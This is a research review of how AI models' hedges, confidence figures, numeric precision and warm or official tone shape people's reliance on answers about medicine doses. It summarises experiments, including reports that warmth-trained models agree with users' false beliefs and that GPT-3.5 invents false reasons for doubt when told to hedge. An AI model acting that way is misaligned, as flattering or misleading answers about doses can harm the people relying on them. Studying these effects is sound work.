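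Andreadis and colleagues conclude that patients may not see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one, but the ranges show only that one person's "rare" can be higher than another person's "common". A single reader usually gets the order right, at least for words that are far apart. In an online quiz described by Kucharski in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, nobody rated "almost no chance" as more likely than "will happen", but people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. An assistant would probably be understood better if it used only a few widely spaced phrases than if it used many different expressions of doubt.

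Readers' expectations also vary with their circumstances. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, surveyed 1,003 adults in England about an imaginary drug. People who were ill, or who lived with someone who was, had higher expectations of suffering a "common" side effect themselves. For "very rare" side effects, the odds of having a higher expectation were nearly five times as high among people without academic qualifications as among graduates, although the sample included only 44 people without qualifications.

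The severity of the outcome has a smaller and less consistent effect. In the pooled studies, people put the likelihood of a "common" side effect at 43% when it was severe and 50% when it was mild, perhaps because they assume that severe harm happens less often. Webster and colleagues found no such difference between kidney failure and dizziness when the side effect was described as "common". For "rare", the difference was reversed, with 55% of people thinking they were very unlikely to get dizziness but only 44% thinking so about kidney failure. The results are not strictly comparable because Webster and colleagues measured what people expected to happen to themselves, and fear may affect those expectations more than it affects estimates for patients in general.

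*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), an online experiment with 924 people, found that readers agreed more closely on what probability words meant when the number was printed next to the word. But the word may still raise readers' expectations. Webster and colleagues' leaflets also gave both, with wording such as "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)", yet 45% of participants thought the side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. In 10 of the 12 samples for which Andreadis and colleagues found data on preferences, most patients wanted numbers, either alone or with words.

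*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the reverse. Many readers would put "unlikely" at about 15%, yet "Another dose is unlikely to hurt you" sounds like permission, and "There is a 15% chance that another dose would hurt you" sounds like a warning.

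### Exact figures as a sign of confidence

A number is less vague than a word, but the number of digits also affects how confident the source seems. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some to a hundredth of a mile (20.85 miles) and others to the nearest mile (21 miles). The volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident.

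In the second experiment described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 people guessed the prices of items. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose whose advice to get in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had given more precise figures.

Treating an exact figure as a sign of knowledge is sensible when the figure comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of significant figures gave information about the estimator that explicit confidence ratings did not. People who are guessing tend to round. More than half of the percentages entered in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten.

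A language model can give a figure to two decimal places even when the figure is uncertain. GLM-4.7 gave a creatinine clearance of 60.57 ml per minute, which was twice what it should have been. The arithmetic was correct, but it used the wrong blood reading. The two decimal places made the result look careful and gave no sign of that error.

Readers don't always trust a figure more because it is precise. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people once they doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness, and Collins and Mandel note that it may not add credibility when it seems unwarranted. *Context, precision, and social perception* compared phrases such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", and found that the impression each made depended heavily on the situation. All these experiments concern human speakers, and none tested doses. Precision may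 influence readers less when an assistant gives the figure, because people expect computers to produce decimals, or it may influence them more, because they expect computers to calculate correctly.

### "About a gram", "1,000 mg" and "650 to 1,000 mg"

An assistant could state a single dose of acetaminophen with a hedge, a probability word or an exact figure, and the reader would have to interpret each of these.

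"About a gram" is clearly approximate, but it doesn't indicate how much more or less the reader can take. Someone with 325 mg tablets could reasonably take three, which is over the limit for that product.

"1,000 mg" looks exact and matches two 500 mg caplets, but because it is a round number, a reader can't tell whether it is the limit itself or a rounded estimate. Lewis (2023) points out in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that round numbers are not always meant as approximations.

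"650 to 1,000 mg" has at least three possible meanings:

- The limit is 650 mg for one product and 1,000 mg for another, so the reader has to check the tablet strength.
- Any dose in the range is acceptable, much as the NHS allows either 500 or 1,000 mg.
- There is one correct limit, and the assistant is not sure where in the range it lies.

A reader who mistakes the first or third meaning for the second may take 1,000 mg when the limit is 650 mg. The assistant can prevent this by giving the dose for each tablet strength: "650 mg if your tablets are 325 mg each, or 1,000 mg if they are 500 mg each."

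Lewis mainly argues that the precision of a figure is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. A forecaster who guesses that a famine has a 12% chance may round to 10% or write "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident. But rounding discards information, and the reader still doesn't know how firm the estimate is. Lewis would keep the 12% and describe separately how well it is likely to hold up as more evidence comes in.

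The same approach suits doses. "1,000 mg, according to the label of the product you named" and "1,000 mg, but I haven't seen the label" are equally precise, but only the second gives the reader a reason to check the packet. Changing the figure to "about a gram" would make the dose harder to follow without explaining what is uncertain. Stating the source helps only if the statement is true, and an assistant can be wrong about what its figure is based on as well as about the dose.

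### What models know and what people think they know

The studies described so far tested words and numbers that people had written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used answers from language models to measure how much of a model's uncertainty reaches readers. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

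In the main experiments, 301 US adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants never saw. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

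The table compares the models' confidence with the readers'. The "matched wording" rows come from a later experiment, in which the wording reflected the model's confidence. A lower ECE is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
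| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between the model and readers the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. With ordinary explanations, readers generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

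Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included unusually many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on the selected questions. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends on telling right answers from wrong ones within the selected set.

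In the second round of experiments, the models were prompted to explain why they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, whatever their real confidence. Readers' confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood at least the order of the hedges.

Across the three models, readers' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation and was lowest when there was none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest answers were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The long explanations did not help readers spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

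Pages of working may lead readers to trust a wrong dose. Hambrick and colleagues warned that equations made a wrong antibiotic dose look convincing, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length alone may have a similar effect.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give false reasons for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the prompt required doubt, the model wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. An assistant that hedged about a correct dose this way could give the reader a false medical reason to reject the dose.

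Steyvers and colleagues tested whether hedges that match the model's confidence would help by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the token probability was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 but no higher than 0.75, and "sure" when it was above 0.75. Both gaps narrowed for all three models (see table).

No participant used an assistant that hedged this way throughout, and the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Choosing the best thresholds wasn't essential, however, because averaged over every setting they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations.

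The matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Someone who doubts a dose of acetaminophen, however, can check the correct limit on the packet.

### What "85% confident" means

Since readers interpret words so differently, an assistant could show its confidence as a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews from March 2025 with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. The interviewers showed them mock conversations about a drug's side effects that showed confidence as a label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%), a label with a drop-down explanation, or ordinary language such as "I can't confirm this information".

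Most participants preferred percentages, which seemed more exact to them. One said that for a drug he would want the figure to be 100%. Others objected that a percentage was vague unless the assistant explained where it came from.

They also disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table applies four of their interpretations to an answer about a dose marked "85% confident".

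| Interpretation of "85%" | What the reader may conclude about the dose |
|---|---|
| The probability that the answer is correct | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of the answer is right, but the dose could be in the wrong part |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | The dose is probably in the source, which may itself be wrong |
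| A sign that the assistant has already checked | There is no need to check it again |

Only the first interpretation matches what researchers measure as calibration. The last is the most dangerous, because it leads people to treat a warning of a 15% error rate as a reason not to look at the packet. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, and none of the participants was over 29, although older people take more medicines.

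Warren and colleagues suggest that assistants explain what their confidence figures represent. For doses, an assistant could write, "When pharmacists checked our answers to questions like this, 85% were right." This wording would rule out the other three interpretations, but the developer would have to do the checks first.

In a June 2025 experiment from the same paper, 5,151 US adults each rated one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The incorrect version of the labetalol answer gave a starting dose that was five times too high. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They trusted percentages slightly less than the labels "high" and "low", although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Perhaps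 readers who see "85%" are more aware that the answer could be wrong than readers who see "high confidence".

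## How hedging changes whether people follow an answer

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" lowers readers' confidence in an answer. It is useful only if it also changes what they do, and does so more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The experiment that comes closest to testing this for medical numbers used yes-or-no medical questions. Later experiments examined how the effect depends on earlier answers, the subject, the level of detail and how the assistant shows uncertainty.

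### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 US crowdworkers answered eight difficult medical questions in September 2023. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web themselves.

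The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group (104 people) saw the AI's answers without hedges. Another (92 people) saw a first-person hedge on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third (94 people) saw an impersonal hedge on half of them, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 people had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

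The table shows estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Used own web search (self-reported) | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
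| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly raised people's accuracy and significantly lowered their agreement with the AI's answers, their confidence in those answers and their willingness to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy.

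People who never saw the AI's answers still gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. Agreement with the AI therefore overstates reliance on it, and comparing groups is more informative than any single percentage. The people without AI were also the fastest and most accurate, but the AI was wrong half of the time.

The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in how often they searched the web. Within the first-person group, however, people searched more often when an answer had a hedge (34.1%) than when it did not (23.0%).

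### Right and wrong answers separately

Kim and colleagues report how accurate people were when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, these figures also show how often people agreed with the AI in each case.

| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (gave the same answer unprompted) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
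| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Hedging reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. When the AI expressed doubt, people still followed about half of its wrong answers, while 35.3% of people reached the same wrong answer on their own.

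The hedges also caused some underreliance. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points and with right answers by 12. In the first-person group, the reductions were 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones.

These figures complicate the finding that first-person hedges work better. The difference in agreement between hedged and unhedged answers was larger in the group that saw impersonal hedges. The advantage of the first-person hedge seems to come partly from its effect on unhedged answers. People in the first-person group agreed with 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while the other two groups agreed with about 67%. Hearing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

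Participants' explanations fit that interpretation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed conflicting sources or a hard question, which gives them less reason to doubt the AI's other answers. The analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory and used four questions of each kind, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

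### A hedge on every answer

Some assistants always hedge, as Claude did in the kidney study. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about doses, 90 right and 10 wrong, and users respond as the impersonal group did. Hedging lowers the share of right answers they follow from 95% to 83%, and the share of wrong answers from 67% to 52%. The table shows the average results for four ways of placing the hedges.

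| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| All 100 | 5.2 | 15.3 |
| 13 chosen at random | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Hedging every answer prevents 1.5 cases of overreliance and adds 10.8 cases of underreliance. This does more good than harm only if following a wrong dose is, on average, more than seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could be true for an infant's infusion, but probably not for an adult's headache tablets. The selective hedge prevents 1.2 cases of overreliance and adds only 0.6 cases of underreliance.

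Whether hedging every answer reduces mistakes depends heavily on how often the assistant is right. At these rates, a hedge stops people from following 15 in every 100 wrong answers and 12 in every 100 right ones. Hedging every answer therefore reduces mistakes only if fewer than about 56% of the answers are right (15 ÷ (15 + 12)). Kim and colleagues' AI was right 50% of the time, which helps explain why random hedges did not reduce accuracy in their experiment. Some models in DoseBench were right less than 56% of the time and others more, while the best models in MedPhysBench were far above 56%.

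Even if the assistant hedged all ten wrong answers and nothing else, users would still follow 5.2 of them, because they follow 52% of hedged wrong answers. That number would fall only if users responded differently to hedges, for instance because the hedge told them exactly what to check.

The example assumes that people react to a hedge in the same way however often they see one, and they probably don't.

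### Earlier answers and the subject of the question

In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for zero points. Each experiment had 50 participants.

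In one experiment, every player met two agents. Both used moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used confident phrases and the other also used doubtful ones, such as "It could be". Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% of the time when the doubtful agent did. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20%.

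People therefore seem to judge a hedge against the assistant's usual tone. A mild hedge is a stronger warning when it comes from an assistant that rarely hedges, which slightly favours selective hedging. From an assistant that doubts everything, "I'm pretty sure" can sound like an endorsement. Players were also less willing to work again with the constantly doubtful agent (39.8%) than with the confident one (74%). Kim and colleagues' first-person group was likewise less willing to use the system. These results give developers a commercial reason to make assistants hedge less.

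Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments varied the subject. The table shows how often players relied on each kind of phrase.

| Kind of phrase | Mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

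Players relied on doubtfully phrased answers about twice as often in the two mathematical subjects as in the other three. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think computers are good at calculating. Medicine was not among the five subjects, but if that belief extends to it, hedges might be least effective on calculated values such as creatinine clearance.

The wording had a far larger effect in this game than in the medical experiment. Reliance ranged from around 10% to over 90%, while Kim and colleagues' hedges changed agreement by 6 to 14 percentage points within each group. This is probably because the players had no other information to judge by. A real answer about a dose contains the number, usually a reason and perhaps a source, and these can outweigh a few words of doubt at the beginning.

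### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Readers may treat a plain statement as confident even though it expresses no confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, published in November 2025, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues compared hedged, plain and emphatic responses. Each of the 304 US participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response about each one. Emphatic responses used words such as "undoubtedly". The researchers also varied the amount of detail. Some responses had one fact and one citation, while others had several of each, plus statistics.

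On average, participants moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. They were also significantly more likely to change sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, but there was no significant difference between emphatic and hedged responses. An assistant that states a wrong dose plainly may therefore persuade people at least as well as one that states it emphatically.

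Adding detail to a hedged response moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position, and removing the hedge from a short response moved them about 5.8 points further. By that measure, a few statistics and citations can offset more than half of a hedge's effect, so readers given a long explanation after "I'm not sure, but" may be nearly as convinced as those given a short answer without the hedge.

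The AI was always right on the factual claims. Participants' judgements were correct 63.3% of the time before they saw its responses and 80.0% afterwards. This design can show whether hedging makes people less likely to follow a correct answer, but not whether it protects them from a wrong one. Across both kinds of claim, participants moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged responses, 17.6% of plain ones and, calculated from the study's counts, 17.5% of emphatic ones.

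Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, and some moved away from its position for that reason. Hedges did not make such misreadings significantly more common, so the extra moves away after hedged responses probably reflect doubt. Both the responses and their tone had more influence on people who began with weaker beliefs. Many people who ask about a dose also begin with weak beliefs.

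Wu and colleagues cite similar evidence from Xu, Song and Lee's *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than underconfident or overconfident wording. Kim and colleagues used first-person hedges that were unrelated to the errors. These hedges improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the system.

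### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

An answer about a dose may include a limit that the model is likely to get right and an interval that it is more likely to get wrong. A hedge at the beginning applies to both. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, published in May 2026, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. In their study, 192 US adults, most of them with a university degree, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini. As in the 2024 experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web.

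The study showed uncertainty with figures and colours instead of verbal hedges. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty. A second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%". A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step. A fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with a darker red for greater uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answer was correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
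|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. One explanation is that marking a few words in red makes the rest of the answer seem reliable. Some participants used the highlights to decide what to check, but others called them visual noise.

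Highlighting seems well suited to doses because it can mark the number itself as uncertain. But the colours came from token probabilities, so a red "1,000" in "1,000 mg" might only mean that the model could also have written "1 g", which is the same dose.

More worryingly, the diagram of reasoning steps made people less likely to check the AI's answers, though it did not change how often they agreed with them. They clicked a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Participants apparently used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. A dose calculation with a reassuring percentage beside each line could similarly discourage people from checking the label.

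The quality of the uncertainty figures limits what the experiment can show about the displays. Villavicencio and colleagues did not calibrate the model's estimates or choose answers with good estimates. One AI answer wrongly listed deep vein blood clots as a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill, with an uncertainty of only 42%. Better estimates might have led to better decisions. Difficulty also mattered, because many people who did check still got the answer wrong.

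The 2026 participants who saw no expressions of uncertainty agreed with 51.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the corresponding group of the 2024 experiment. Many of the 2026 participants said they already knew that AI makes mistakes, which may have reduced the effect of hedging. The AI's answers and the participants' education also differed between the experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence that people have become more sceptical.

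### Assistants that keep getting it wrong

Users could in principle learn from experience whether an assistant's confidence indicates accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues studied how well people adapt to an adviser's record. Their experiments varied the adviser's accuracy rather than its hedging. Undergraduates first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

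In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
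|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. The students had been very unsure of their answer to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. A third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used a question that each student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, students gave in 67% of the time when the adviser had always been right and 21% of the time when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

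The same experiment gave some students only a one-line hint stating the answer. Hints persuaded 17% of students, and conversations persuaded 42%. The arguments made in the conversations were all for wrong answers, but they were evidently more persuasive than the bare claim.

Students without feedback had some awareness of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this had no visible effect on whether they followed the adviser in the last conversation. All the students had read beforehand that the adviser might not always be correct.

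Jones and colleagues found that trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Most users get almost no feedback on medical numbers, because someone who takes too much acetaminophen once or twice will usually feel fine, and someone who waits longer than necessary will never find out that they could have taken a dose sooner. Users can notice how often an assistant hedges, as the trivia players did, but they have little chance to learn whether the hedged answers are the wrong ones. If an assistant does hedge more often when it is wrong, the developer will probably have to tell users.

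The experiments were a severe test because GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade and allowed to say false things. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake might argue less forcefully or give in when the user objects.

### From yes-or-no questions to doses

None of these experiments asked participants to give a dose or another medical number. The closest was a question in Villavicencio and colleagues' study about whether people should take both the cholesterol drug simvastatin and the sleeping pill Ambien at night. Warren and colleagues showed people a dose of labetalol but measured how accurate it seemed, not whether anyone would take it.

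Verbal hedges probably also reduce reliance on answers about doses. They reduced reliance in medical questions, trivia and fact-checking, across different participants and measures, and there is no obvious reason why "I'm not sure, but" would make a dose more convincing. The size of the effect is much less certain because, for several reasons, it could be larger or smaller for doses.

The effect of a hedge may depend on whether the user can easily check the answer. Kim and colleagues chose questions that a quick web search would not answer. If a hedge prompts someone to read an acetaminophen packet, it could prevent nearly all the harm from a wrong answer. But a user who asks about an antibiotic dose in kidney failure may be left doubting the number without finding a better one.

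The experiments also had lower stakes than real use, because participants were not in pain and would not have to take any medicine. In real use, people might heed a hedge more because they fear an overdose, or less because they have a bad headache.

Yes-or-no questions also hide the size of an error, so agreement rates can't show whether hedges stop people from following the most dangerous answers.

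Finally, a person who rejects a "yes" has only "no" left, while someone who doubts a dose can take part of it. Research on advice often measures this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final number − initial number) ÷ (advised number − initial number)

Suppose someone plans to take 500 mg of acetaminophen, reads "I'm not sure, but I think you can take 1,000 mg" and settles on 750 mg. The weight of advice is (750 − 500) ÷ (1,000 − 500) = 0.5. Kim and colleagues did not use this measure because it requires an initial answer, which they did not expect participants to have.

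Taking somewhat less than a hedged answer suggests is reasonable when an assistant slightly overstates a painkiller dose, but it is a poor response to a tenfold error. If the right dose is 75 mg and the assistant suggests 750 mg with a hedge, a cautious user who takes half of the suggested amount still takes 375 mg, five times the right dose.

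## How a friendly or official tone changes answers and reliance

An assistant can give the same acetaminophen limits in a flat, friendly or official tone. If the limits are identical, the tone can affect only what the reader does with them. In practice the limits may differ, because the training or instructions that make a model friendlier can also change its answers. A friendly assistant could therefore do harm by giving more wrong answers, by making people more willing to accept them, or both.

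Tests on models can measure the first effect. The second requires human readers and answers that differ only in tone.

### Warmer models make more errors

The main evidence on how a friendly tone changes answers comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, April 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language but the same facts. They then trained five 2024 models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

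To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers measured how much more likely a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions from four tests, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical questions were exam questions from MedQA, which the researchers made more conversational. For example, "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became a question about the user's brother. GPT-4o marked the models' free-text answers, after the researchers had checked its marking against human judgements.

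Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests.

The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as one expressing sadness or a wrong belief about the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

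| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| A remark about high or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship to the model | 6.55 |
| – deference or admiration | 5.24 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| – sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The baseline gap, for questions with neither a belief nor an emotion, varies slightly because these estimates come from several statistical models. The paper compares the 12.1 points in the last row with a baseline of 6.8 points, not 7.43.

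According to the paper's abstract, errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. For questions with nothing added, the average increase was below 10 points on all four tests. The averages exceed 10 only when the user is sad or states a wrong belief, and none is close to 30. The abstract's range presumably describes particular models on particular tests and messages. A better estimate is an increase of 7 to 9 points for someone who simply asks a medical question, and about 11 or 12 for someone who is upset or already has a wrong answer in mind.

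The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's mistaken belief, which is a form of sycophancy. They also endorsed myths that the user had only asked about. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might say it is fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

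### What the controls show about doses

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

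Reply length also explains little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length lowered the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on school mathematics problems and a broad general-knowledge exam, except that Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on the exam. All five refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests could easily conclude that the warm model was as reliable as the original.

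Warm models kept their mathematics scores, which suggests that they can still add up three doses of acetaminophen. But a school problem supplies all the numbers, while someone asking about a painkiller relies on the model to supply the dose limits and apply the right one. In DoseBench, GPT-4o-mini did the arithmetic correctly and still approved 2,000 mg at once. The mathematics test also required answers in a fixed format, whereas the extra errors appeared in free conversation, which is how people ask about medicines.

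MedQA is closer to the subject, but its questions are mostly about diagnosis and treatment, and its scores don't measure how large the extra errors are.

To test directly whether warmth makes a model more permissive, researchers could ask original and warm models the DoseBench questions, with and without a sentence such as "I feel awful, and I think four caplets would be fine," and compare the number of false approvals. Warmth may have this effect because a person who asks about another dose usually hopes for a yes, and a warm model is more likely to agree with what the user already believes.

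Developers can also make a model friendlier without retraining, by instructing it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found similar but smaller and less consistent losses. The largest were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a wrong belief.

Newer assistants may have less of a problem because AI companies use more elaborate training than this experiment did, but OpenAI still withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o because it made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection from people, who often soften the truth to be kind and may rate friendly answers higher than correct ones. If so, training on examples of kind but honest disagreement might help, but they did not test that.

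Giving a model a professional role can also change the substance of its answers. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians compared answers from models with and without a medical persona. In judgements they made with at least 50% confidence, they preferred the medical persona 77.5% of the time for safety and 59.2% of the time for its reasoning about how urgently patients needed care. The answers they preferred weren't necessarily correct.

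### Friendly wording and wrong answers

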